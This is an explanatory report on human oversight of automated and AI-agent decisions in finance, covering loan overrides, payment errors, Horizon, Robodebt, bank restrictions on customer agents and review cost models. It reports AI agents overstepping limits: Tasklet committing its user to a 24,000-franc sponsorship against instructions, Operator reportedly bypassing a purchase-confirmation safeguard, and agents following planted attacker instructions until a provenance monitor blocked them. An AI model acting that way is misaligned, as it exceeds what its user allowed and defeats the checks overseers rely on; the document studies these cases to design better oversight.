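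## Deference in financial decisions

A security analyst may never hear about an attack that an agent wrongly dismissed. In finance, some mistakes come to light the next day and others never do. Deference therefore works differently in lending, investment advice, payments and accounting:

| Decision | Who usually reviews it | What the reviewer can see | How soon an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | A loan officer or underwriter | The credit score, the application and sometimes the applicant | A bad loan shows after months or years, a wrongly refused one almost never |
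| Investment advice | The investor | The recommendation and past returns | Often after years, because luck hides bad advice |
| Payments | A clerk or the account holder | The recipient, the amount and the account number | Often within days, though the money may be gone |
| Accounting records | A bookkeeper, branch manager or auditor | The balances and some of the transactions behind them | At the next reconciliation or audit, if an independent record exists |

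### When loan officers overrule a credit score

Banks have used statistical credit scores for decades, so researchers know more about how loan officers treat a score than about how they treat an AI agent. A credit score estimates how likely an applicant is to repay. The officer can often override it by lending to an applicant with a low score or refusing one with a high score.

A bank's records eventually show the outcome of these overrides only when the officer makes a loan the algorithm advised against. If the officer instead refuses an applicant the algorithm would have accepted, the bank never learns whether that person would have repaid. If 90 of 100 applicants refused in this way would have repaid, the bank has lost 90 good customers, but its default figures will not reflect that loss.

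Experiments can avoid part of this problem. In *Rise of the Machines* (2025), Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams describe a car lender that randomly assigned applications to an algorithm or to human underwriters. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. However, the experiment compared two complete ways of underwriting and did not isolate the cases in which a person saw a score and overruled it.

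Anna Costello, Andrea Down and Mihir Mehta tested overrides more directly in *Machine + Man* (2020). Lenders chosen at random received a slider that let them adjust a credit model's recommendation. They departed further from the model than lenders without the slider, and their portfolios performed better afterwards.

These results are compatible if overrides help mainly when the person knows something the model doesn't. A business lender may have heard that a customer has just lost its largest contract. An underwriter who sees only the same application form as the algorithm has no such advantage.

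Officers also override scores for reasons that have little to do with risk. In *Information or Insurance?*, Martin Brown and colleagues found that loan officers at Swiss banks used their discretion to keep small-business clients' ratings steady when the scores moved. These adjustments did little to predict which loans would go bad. The researchers suggest that officers were partly protecting clients from worse loan terms.

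When a bank forbids loan officers from overriding a credit score, they may still use their own judgement when entering the data behind it. Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a bank that based its decisions on the score alone but rewarded officers for the volume of loans. When an application fell below the cut-off, officers tended to re-enter it with different information until it passed. Loans that had needed more attempts were more likely to default.

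A score can increase people's effort instead of reducing it. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Daniel Paravisini and Antoinette Schoar, 2013) describes an experiment with the credit committees of a Colombian bank. Committees worked harder and reached more decisions even when they only expected to receive a score later. This expectation seems to have given them a reason to use the information they already had.

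An accurate score can also change people's goals. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2021) asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about either bail or government loans for home improvements. In the loan task, seeing an algorithm's risk estimates made people's predictions more accurate but also made them more cautious, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. A government that offers such loans to help poorer households might not want that result, and checking the algorithm's accuracy would not reveal it.

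An AI agent that prepares a whole loan file could make useful overrides rarer. The lenders who benefited from the slider probably had their own knowledge to add. An officer who reads the agent's summary instead of interviewing applicants will have less of that knowledge, and may do no better than someone who accepts every recommendation.

### Investors and automated advice

The person who reviews investment advice is usually the investor, who may have asked for it because they can't judge investments. Investment returns also give them poor feedback on the advice. If an adviser's choices earn on average one percentage point a year less than a low-fee index fund, and the gap varies from year to year with a standard deviation of five points, the investor would need about 100 years of results to clearly distinguish the shortfall from chance.

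In *Algorithm Aversion in Delegated Investing* (2023), Germann and Merkle had young adults choose whether to tie their earnings to a human fund manager or an algorithm. They showed no general dislike of the algorithm and, unlike participants in Dietvorst's forecasting experiments, did not lose confidence in it faster than in the human after a mistake. They cared about returns but could not separate skill from luck when choosing.

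Field data suggest that automated advice helps some investors much more than others. Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi studied customers of an Indian brokerage who adopted an automated tool for balancing their portfolios (*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, 2019). People who had held fewer than five stocks became better diversified, and their portfolios performed better. People who had held more than ten traded more, with no effect on their average performance. Customers chose whether to adopt the tool, so other changes in their behaviour could explain part of these results.

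Advice from a language model can be harder to judge because the conversation influences people. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takehiro Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) had 64 people discuss investments with language-model advisers. The advisers were often as good as human ones at finding out what people wanted. When they misunderstood someone's needs, however, they could steer that person towards unsuitable investments, and participants were poor at noticing differences in the quality of the advice. Participants said they trusted an extroverted adviser more and were more satisfied with it, even though it gave worse advice. They might have been more careful if they had been investing their own savings.

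Many people say they check AI advice about their own money. *AI Consumer Research*, commissioned by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, is an April 2026 survey of 5,026 UK bank customers. Among those who had used AI when choosing investments, 78% said they compared its advice with other information and 13% said they spoke to a person at a financial company. Only 18% said they followed the suggestion, and 6% said they ignored it.

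These answers don't rule out over-reliance. People could choose more than one answer, and someone who compares a recommendation with a second website may be looking for agreement. The survey also relied on people's memory of what they did, and it didn't record whether the advice was good.

### A $900 million payment with three approvals

A clerk who approves a payment can see more of the decision than an investor can. The recipient, amount and account number fit on one screen, and someone often notices a mistake when reconciling the accounts. But the reviewer can still misunderstand what the software will do with these fields, even if each one is correct.

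In August 2020 Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Its software required staff to enter a repayment of the whole loan and divert the principal to an internal account. The diversion required entries in three fields, but staff filled in only one. According to the federal court judgment of February 2021, three people approved the transaction, including a senior manager, and all believed the principal would stay inside the bank. The principal went to the lenders instead, and the bank sent out almost $900 million of its own money.

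Citibank discovered the mistake the next day, too late to stop the payment, and asked for the money back. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and an appeals court did not rule in Citibank's favour until September 2022.

The three people shared a mistaken idea of how the software worked. It had not recommended anything, so this was not a clear case of automation bias. They saw a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it did not include the amount. A fourth approver with the same mistaken idea would probably have approved the payment too. Displaying the total about to leave the bank would have given all of them a reason to stop.

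### Horizon and the missing cash

A mistake in accounting software can look like someone's misconduct, because people use the software's records to judge what happened. The Post Office's Horizon system made errors that looked like misconduct by the people who ran its branches.

Post Office branches across the UK began using Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, in 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as independent businesses, counted their cash and stock and compared the total with Horizon's. If Horizon's figure was higher, the Post Office generally held them responsible for the difference. Courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases linked to Horizon.

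The Horizon software could report false shortfalls. In 2015, a subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland was recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash when the screen did not respond. The subpostmaster pressed Enter repeatedly, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, leaving a false shortfall of £24,000.

Subpostmasters could count their cash, but they had limited access to the data behind Horizon's balance. Horizon had no button for disputing a shortfall at the end of an accounting period. They had to make up the difference or accept it as a debt before they could carry on trading.

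Many subpostmasters refused to believe the figures from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the Post Office's helpline 91 times about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000 and won in 2007. The court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs, and he went bankrupt. As a human reviewer should, he had noticed that the figures looked wrong and reported it repeatedly, but he could not make anyone investigate.

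Deference to the computer explains part of the Post Office's behaviour. Investigators often started from a shortfall shown in Horizon and looked for its cause in the subpostmaster's conduct. But the public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams concluded in July 2025 that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. Employees who knew this and still insisted that the data were accurate were not showing automation bias.

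The Post Office also had an interest in defending Horizon. It relied on the system throughout its network, recovered money from subpostmasters, and brought many of the prosecutions itself. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to disclose problems with Horizon and had "steamrolled" subpostmasters who challenged its accuracy.

The law made the subpostmasters' position worse. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed that rule, courts presumed that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. To produce such evidence, subpostmasters needed Fujitsu's records of known faults, which they generally didn't have. In 2019, a High Court judge who had heard detailed evidence about those faults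 found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust".

A company whose accounting agent reports missing cash could unintentionally repeat some of this. If a manager treats the agent's balance as proof, the employee under suspicion has to explain a number they can't inspect. Automation bias would start the process, but the company could still stop it by giving the employee access to the transaction records and a fair way to dispute the result.

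Auditors in one experiment relied too little on AI. Benjamin Commerford and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's financial estimates, and told some that it came from their firm's AI system and others that it came from a human specialist (*Man Versus Machine*). Auditors who thought the evidence came from AI proposed smaller corrections to the client's figures. Telling every finance professional to be more sceptical of computers could therefore leave errors in clients' accounts.

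### Robodebt and the removal of human checks

In the Horizon case, the people closest to the evidence objected but lacked power. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government removed most of the officials who might have looked at the evidence.

The scheme ran from 2015 to late 2019 and aimed to recover welfare overpayments. It compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures differed and the person did not supply further evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

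Averaging goes wrong whenever income is uneven. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job, and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gives an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the system will calculate an overpayment of A$200 for each of those 13 fortnights and bill the person A$2,600 that they don't owe.

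Before Robodebt, officials checked cases individually and could ask employers for payroll records. Under the scheme, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes payslips several years old. In 2021 the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people.

Automation bias poorly explains why the government launched and continued Robodebt. The computer did the arithmetic as intended. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income to calculate debts in this way did not fit the law, while ministers expected large savings. In July 2023, the Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Some recipients may have paid because they assumed the government's figure was correct, which would be deference to the computer, to the government or to both.

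Tribunal rulings did not correct the problem either. Tribunal members found in individual cases that averages did not prove a debt, but the government did not appeal those decisions and kept using the method on other people. A known error can therefore go uncorrected for years if the institution that receives the complaints also benefits from it.

### US banks and their customers' agents

People now defer to AI agents in household finance, where the account holder may be the only reviewer. In October 2026, several large US banks restricted agents that log in with a customer's password. According to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup do not let such agents act in customer accounts, while Wells Fargo changed its terms so that customers use agents at their own risk. These institutions still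 let some outside software read account data, such as balances, but not move money.

Much of the alarm about agents acting on their own goes back to one article. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 22 October, cited unnamed sources who said banks had detected outside agents in customer accounts. Mills reported that in most cases customers had given the agents their login details, and that some agents had attempted actions that appeared independent of the customer's instructions. Two people then confirmed to Reuters that banks were blocking agents, but the Reuters report, carried by Dunya News as *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026), attributed the claim about independent actions to Axios. Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

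The known examples are milder than the word "rogue" suggests. Mills told CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that agents were not hacking or emptying accounts. The report's example of an unapproved action is an agent that phoned a bank with a complaint without consulting the customer. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* notes that neither the Axios nor the Reuters report led to a confirmed case of a customer losing money. Attempts by agents to move money may also still be rare, since Schwab's chief executive said the company blocked them 10 to 20 times a week.

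A customer who shares a password with an agent has delegated a task, but this doesn't show automation bias, because the customer may never have seen what the agent was about to do. An agent logged in as the customer has the customer's permissions and leaves no separate record, so the bank cannot distinguish a payment the customer read and approved from one the agent chose alone.

The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move a customer's idle cash from a checking account, where the average US interest rate is 0.1%, to an account paying 3% or more. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that paying 3% on such deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year. An agent with a password can send money to the wrong place, so the security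 risk is real. But blocking agents also stops them from moving savings to a better account, which may be exactly what the user wants.

By November, more banks had decided to hold customers responsible for their AI agents' mistakes. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citibank, Citizens and PNC treat whatever an agent does as authorised by the customer who gave it access. JPMorgan's new terms do the same from January 2027. Customers may still have some protection, because federal consumer law can override a bank's terms, as Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) points out.

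Such terms give customers a strong reason to check an agent's work but no better way to do it. They also equate giving an agent access with approving each payment. Bank of America, by contrast, wants a person to approve money leaving an account and is restricting agents while it works out who is liable, according to The Paypers.

Banks can supervise their own agents more closely because they control the software and the records. A Morgan Stanley executive quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Major banks accelerate adoption of autonomous agentic AI* (2026) promised that people would always oversee the bank's agents and that the agents would not make portfolio decisions. A bank may have to show that it has kept such a promise, since Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) advises keeping records of when staff approved or stopped an agent's actions.

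### A deal made while the user slept

In one widely reported case, an agent committed its user to a payment of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The *New York Times* described the case in March 2026, in an article reprinted as The Star's *AI agents* (2026). Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a small San Francisco technology company, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. One evening in January he asked an agent called Tasklet to arrange it and went to bed. The agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship, against Heyneman's instructions.

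Heyneman couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid almost €4,000 to attend, but he had wanted to go, so it isn't clear how much of that he would have spent anyway. The article does not report that he paid any of the 24,000 francs, so that figure is the amount committed, not an established loss. The article also doesn't reproduce his instructions or the agent's messages, so it is difficult to judge how plainly the agent disobeyed him.

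Heyneman delegated the negotiation to the agent overnight, and nobody reviewed the agreement before the agent made it. He may have trusted the agent too much, but he didn't accept a bad proposal that he could have examined. A rule requiring his approval for payments would not have prevented the problem, because the agent made the commitment in a conversation and no money moved. Andrew Lee, whose company makes Tasklet, suggested letting an agent draft any number of emails but requiring permission to send them.

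An approval step helps only if the agent can't bypass it. In February 2025, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought some. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* records that the purchase cost $31.43 and that Operator had reportedly bypassed a safeguard requiring the user's confirmation. OpenAI acknowledged the failure. The small loss did not result from complacency, because Fowler never received a confirmation request.

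### How much control people would give an agent

The FCA survey offers some evidence of how many people would delegate in this way. It described AI services with increasing freedom to act, and asked people whether they would definitely or probably use them. Each person considered one of five areas of finance, two of which appear here beside the overall result:

| What the AI would do | All five areas | Moving money between accounts | Managing insurance |
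|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend an action | 36% | 24% | 46% |
| Act with permission each time | 30% | 21% | 39% |
| Act alone within rules the user has set | 20% | 16% | 24% |

In its July 2026 review of AI, the FCA translated the 20% into 11 million UK adults. This is a forecast from a hypothetical question, and people often behave differently when they have to give a real product access to their savings. Actual delegation was much rarer. Of the 16% who already used AI for personal finance, only 14% had given it continuing access to their data, accounts or software, which is about 2% of everyone surveyed. Respondents also saw the three versions in order, and the contrast may have made the last one seem riskier.

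The people most willing to delegate financial decisions to AI may also be the least likely to check its work. The survey compared regular AI users who trusted AI to admit when it didn't know something or to avoid giving misleading information with regular users who did not. About 51% of the trusting group were likely to use a service that acted alone, compared with 21% of the other group. The trusting group were also more likely to believe that they could complain through an official route if a general-purpose chatbot gave them bad investment advice (39% compared with 18%). No such route exists, but some of them may be relying on it.

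## When human review pays, and which actions need it

Having a person approve every payment an agent prepares will prevent some losses, but it will also delay sound payments and add the cost of checking. Review is worthwhile when the losses it prevents are larger than the cost of the delays and the checking, so it may be worthwhile for only some of an agent's payments.

### The net benefit of one review

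On average, reviewing one action is worth:

e·d·L − (1 − e)·f·B − c

Here e is the agent's error rate, d is the reviewer's detection rate, and f is the false rejection rate. L is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, B is the cost of blocking a sound action, and c is the cost of the review.

With probability e·d, the agent makes an error and the reviewer catches it, which saves L. With probability (1 − e)·f, the reviewer blocks a sound action, which costs B. The company pays c regardless of the outcome. The formula assumes that catching an error prevents all of L, so L should include only the harm the reviewer can still prevent. For example, if an analyst reopens a wrongly closed alert a day late, the intruder may already have copied some files, and L should exclude that harm.

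Suppose a payment agent is wrong 1% of the time. The clerk who reviews its work blocks 2% of the sound payments, each blocked payment costs $100 in late fees and follow-up work, and each review costs $5. A review then costs $6.98 on average, including $1.98 from blocking sound payments. If the clerk catches 80% of errors, 0.8% of reviews prevent a loss, so review saves money when a wrong payment would lose more than about $873 (6.98 ÷ 0.008). If the clerk catches only 20%, the loss must exceed $3,490.

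For 1,000 payments with a loss of $2,000 per error, the totals are:

| | Clerk catches 80% | Clerk catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Losses prevented | $16,000 | $4,000 |
| Cost of blocking sound payments | $1,980 | $1,980 |
| Cost of the reviews | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Net benefit | $9,020 | −$2,980 |

A more accurate agent makes review harder to justify. If a new version is wrong only 0.2% of the time and the clerk still catches 80% of its errors, review pays only above about $4,370. But people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If the clerk catches only 40%, the threshold doubles to about $8,750, ten times the original figure.

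The detection rate, the false rejection rate and the cost also affect one another. In an experiment on approval prompts by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers detected 76% of unsafe requests when a fuller prompt explained the action's consequence, compared with 45% when they saw a short description. With the fuller prompt, they also wrongly rejected more safe requests (14% compared with 8%) and took 33 seconds instead of 16. With an error rate of 1%, a blocking cost of $100 and reviewers paid $36 an hour, review with either prompt would pay for itself when the loss from an error exceeds roughly $1,900. At that loss, the cost of the extra blocked payments cancels the benefit of the fuller prompt's higher detection rate. For a loss of $10,000, however, the fuller prompt is worth about $61 per payment and the short one about $37. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so participants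 may have rejected requests more readily than a clerk who rarely sees an error would.

### What happens when people and AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people and AI systems working together with each working alone. It measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but on average they did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

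The average combines very different results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Combinations also did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27). They seemed to do better when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, but that gain was small enough to be due to chance.

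Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone.

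In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a clerk does with an approval prompt. The result is therefore a serious warning about human review, but it doesn't settle whether review pays, because many of the experiments scored accuracy, which ignores what each mistake costs. The clerk who catches 80% of errors lowers accuracy from 99% to 97.8%, yet saves the company about $9 per payment when an error costs $2,000. Where a wrong rejection costs about as much as a missed error, as with assigning invoices to budget categories, a company has much less reason to let a person overrule a more accurate agent.

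*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) later found a similar pattern with generative AI. It used AI agents to find and read the research, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results also included the AI working alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some errors may remain.

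In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The analysis compared separate experiments, so other differences between them could explain this, but it fits the bird and hotel results. For example, a clerk who phones the supplier about a changed bank account adds information the agent doesn't have, whereas rereading the invoice repeats work the agent may already do better.

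### Cost, delay and false assurance

Human review is most worthwhile when an error would be expensive and the reviewer can find evidence the agent didn't have. Catching one error can then save more than hundreds of routine checks cost. But reviewers also cost money, delay decisions, and can make everyone else overconfident.

Human review can cost more than running the AI model. The Business Times cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight accounted for 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, while the AI model's usage charges accounted for 20% to 25%. The finding covers only one agent, and the article gives no details of how much harm the oversight prevented. But it shows how requiring approval for every action can use up most of the expected saving.

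Delay affects every action the reviewer sees, including the sound ones, so a company should add its cost to c. If waiting for the clerk costs an average of $3 per payment in the earlier example, the threshold rises from $873 to about $1,250. In security, delay can do far more damage than a mistake. Suppose an agent proposes disconnecting a computer on which malicious software is encrypting files. If an analyst takes twenty minutes to approve this, the software has twenty more minutes to spread. If the disconnection is a mistake, one employee might lose an hour's work, and the analyst can undo it afterwards. The company would do better to let the agent act and have the analyst check later.

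False assurance doesn't appear in the formula, because it changes what the company allows the agent to do. Suppose managers will accept an average loss of $10 on any payment. With an error rate of 1% and no review, they can let the agent pay up to $1,000. If they believe a clerk catches 80% of errors, they can raise the limit to $5,000 and expect the same average loss. But if the clerk catches only 20%, the average loss on a $5,000 payment is $40, four times the loss on a $1,000 payment with no clerk.

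Ben Green describes the same problem when he objects that human oversight can make a flawed system seem safe enough to use. Reviewers can also misjudge how much protection they provide. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a new trace display, and people who used it caught no more errors than before but felt more confident when they missed one.

### Choosing which actions to review

The formula helps to choose actions for review because several features of an action affect L or e:

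| Feature | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Size of loss | A larger loss raises L | A $50,000 transfer compared with a $400 invoice |
| Reversibility | The company counts only the loss it can't recover | A regular supplier can credit an overpayment, but a fraudster won't return it |
| Novelty | The agent has no record on this kind of action, so e may be high | The first payment to a supplier in another country |
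| Uncertainty | Something about this case raises e | The invoice and the purchase order show different amounts |

These features matter most in combination. Suppose the agent is wrong 0.2% of the time on payments to a known account and 5% of the time on payments to an account that has just changed. If the company loses the full amount of each wrong payment, and the clerk catches 80% of errors in both groups, the net benefit of review is:

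| Amount | Known account | Changed account |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | −$6.36 | $9.10 |
| $3,000 | −$2.20 | $113.10 |
| $50,000 | $73.00 | $1,993.10 |

A rule based only on the amount might send every payment above $1,000 to the clerk. It would miss the $400 payment to a changed account, which is worth checking, and waste the clerk's time on the $3,000 payment to a known account.

Reversibility can change these answers. If the known supplier would return 90% of a mistaken $3,000 payment, the company stands to lose only $300 plus the trouble of recovering the other $2,700. Deleting a file is similarly reversible if there is a recent backup. An email to the wrong customer can't be reversed, even if its cost looks small in the accounts, because nobody can make the recipient forget what it said.

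A short record of success doesn't make an action routine. If the agent has handled 50 payments of a new kind without an error, its true error rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a possible loss of $3,000, review is worth its cost unless the error rate is below about 0.3%. The company would need more than 1,000 payments in a row without an error to show a rate that low with the same confidence, and someone would have to check that those payments were correct.

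The agent's stated confidence is a poor substitute for such a record, since a good forgery may leave the agent fully confident. Signs from outside the agent, such as a recent change of account or a database search that failed to run, are safer to rely on.

The formula also treats each action separately, so it can miss an error that the agent repeats. An agent that overcharges 20,000 customers by $5 has cost them $100,000, although no single charge would have been worth a $5 review. Checking a few cases whenever the agent starts a new type of work or receives an update could catch this early. Fraudsters who learn that the company doesn't review payments below $900 will send invoices for $850, and the error rate for small payments will rise. Reviewing a random share of small payments makes that tactic riskier.

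### Limits, delays and separation of duties

Some controls reduce losses without relying on a reviewer's attention. A limit on the amount an agent can pay caps L directly. The limit has to cover the day's total as well as each payment, or an agent that reads a manipulated document could still make fifty payments of $800. A security team can set similar limits, for example by letting an agent lock one employee's account but not a whole department's. But legitimate work above the limit has to wait for a person.

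A delay before execution makes some irreversible actions reversible. If a company holds a payment to a new account for 24 hours, staff can cancel it if the real supplier calls or the daily reconciliation reveals a mismatch. Citibank discovered its mistaken Revlon payment the next day, so a one-day hold could have let it cancel the transfer. But a hold helps only if new evidence is likely to arrive in that time and someone is responsible for acting on it.

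Separation of duties is the rule that whoever prepares a consequential action may not also approve it. In a company without agents, one clerk might enter a supplier's bank details and another release the payment. A dishonest clerk would then need an accomplice, and a colleague could catch an honest mistake.

Using an agent can defeat this rule even when the company appears to follow it. If a clerk tells an agent to prepare a payment and then approves it, the same person controls both steps. An agent that can edit the supplier database might also copy a fraudster's account number into it from a forged email, then prepare a payment that looks right because it matches the database. The company therefore has to separate permission to change supplier details from permission to prepare payments, and have someone who did neither approve the payment.

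The software has to enforce this separation through different accounts and passwords. Instructing the agent not to approve its own work is weaker, because the agent may misread the instruction, and if it is logged in as the approving clerk, it can release the money. Using a second person for every payment would be expensive, so the rule makes most sense for actions that would need review anyway, such as large transfers and changes to bank details.

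### Judging an action by its consequence

Companies often decide what needs approval by the type of action. An agent might read files freely but need permission to send one outside the company. This approach fails when several permitted steps add up to a forbidden result. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent that put restricted invoice data in a report for an approved auditor.

The proposed solution is to judge the action by its consequence. A monitor outside the agent records every file the agent reads or writes and tracks which data went into each new file. Before the agent sends anything, the monitor checks where the contents came from against the user's original restriction. It then classifies the action as allowed, a violation, or unknown if the record is incomplete. The monitor doesn't use the agent's account of what it did, so a misleading summary can't affect the classification.

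The researchers tested it as an automatic gate that blocked violations and unknown cases. Two agents built on small open models each attempted 120 tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions. The agents carried out unauthorised actions in 52 and 58 of these tasks without the gate, and in 6 and 7 with it. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks when the gate was in place.

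The monitor needs complete records and a clear statement of what the user allows. When Hossain and colleagues removed the comparison with the user's restriction, the monitor detected only 37.5% of the violations that built up over several steps, down from 86%. When they removed part of the activity record and blocked unknown cases, the agents completed only 77% of legitimate tasks. The researchers suggest sending unknown cases to a person and stating which evidence is missing. That would give the reviewer a specific question to answer, although they haven't tested whether people answer it well.

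Reviewers still struggled with the hardest cases, in which a violation depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw a plain log or a statement of the consequence. For a result the company never permits, such as sending customer records outside the firm, an automatic block may be safer than human review.

### How often to check during a long task

An agent that takes twelve steps could ask for confirmation after every step, only at the end, or somewhere in between. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a mathematical model to find the schedule that takes the least time. They had watched eight people use agents. The participants typically checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, searched the steps from the beginning for the first mistake. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited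 while it redid the rest.

The model estimates the time each possible checkpoint would take:

time to confirm + the sum, over all steps since the last checkpoint, of (chance that the first error occurs at that step × time to find it, correct it and redo the work)

It adds the expected time for the rest of the task, then works backwards from the final step to find the best schedule. Frequent checkpoints take more time to confirm but leave fewer steps to search and repeat after an error. In one example, the agent's five steps succeed with probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and each check or repeated step takes the same time. Once the user has verified the first step, the fastest schedule has checkpoints after the second, third and fifth.

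Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The scheduled checkpoints cut the average time per task by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, from 265 to 229 seconds. Nearly all of the saving came from tasks with an early mistake, where the time fell by about 29%. Checkpoints made little difference when the mistake came in the middle of the task and added 4.5% to the time when it came late. Every task in the main comparison contained an error, so the average saving would probably shrink or disappear with an agent that is usually right.

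The model also assumes that people recognise an error when they check. In the earlier observations, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The model treats everything before a confirmed checkpoint as correct, so nobody goes back to look for a missed error.

The model counts only time, so a schedule that saves 36 seconds could still let an agent send money to a stranger between two checkpoints. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other costs and requiring confirmation before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. For a payment agent, the model could schedule checks while the agent gathers documents, and a fixed rule could require approval before money leaves the account.

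### What a second reviewer adds

Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors will together catch 84% if their misses are independent, because both will miss only 40% of 40%, or 16%. But if 40% of the errors are payments based on forgeries too good for either reviewer to notice, both will catch the same 60%, and the second reviewer won't catch anything the first missed.

Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that one clerk's miss tells you nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they always miss the same errors. The share that both miss is:

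0.4 × 0.4 + correlation × 0.4 × 0.6

| Correlation between misses | Errors both miss | Errors they catch together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 78% |
| 0.56 | 29% | 71% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |

If a second review costs $6.98, as in the earlier example, it is worth doing when the potential loss exceeds about $2,900, provided the two clerks' misses are independent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, that threshold rises to about $6,600. Giving the second clerk different evidence, such as the supplier's payment history, should reduce the correlation more than asking both clerks to read the same screen carefully.

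### AI models make many of the same mistakes

An AI model can review every action at low cost, without the lapses in attention that people have over a long shift. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, an automated check caught far more of them than people did. A company might therefore use one model to check another, or have several models vote. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

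Different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

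In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured the effect on panels of AI judges that choose the better of two responses. They built a panel of ten judges by giving each of five small open models two styles of instruction. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. To find the equivalent number of independent judges, they divided the panel size, n, by 1 + (n − 1) × correlation. The ten judges supplied about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

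Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Their majority vote on the same test was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one of them alone. Adding weaker models increased the independent information, but made the vote slightly less accurate. A company therefore needs a reviewer that is accurate as well as different from its agent.

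An AI reviewer's overall accuracy can therefore be a misleading guide to its detection rate, which is the share of the agent's errors it catches. Suppose an agent and an AI reviewer are each right 92% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. The reviewer will then catch only about 40% of the agent's errors.

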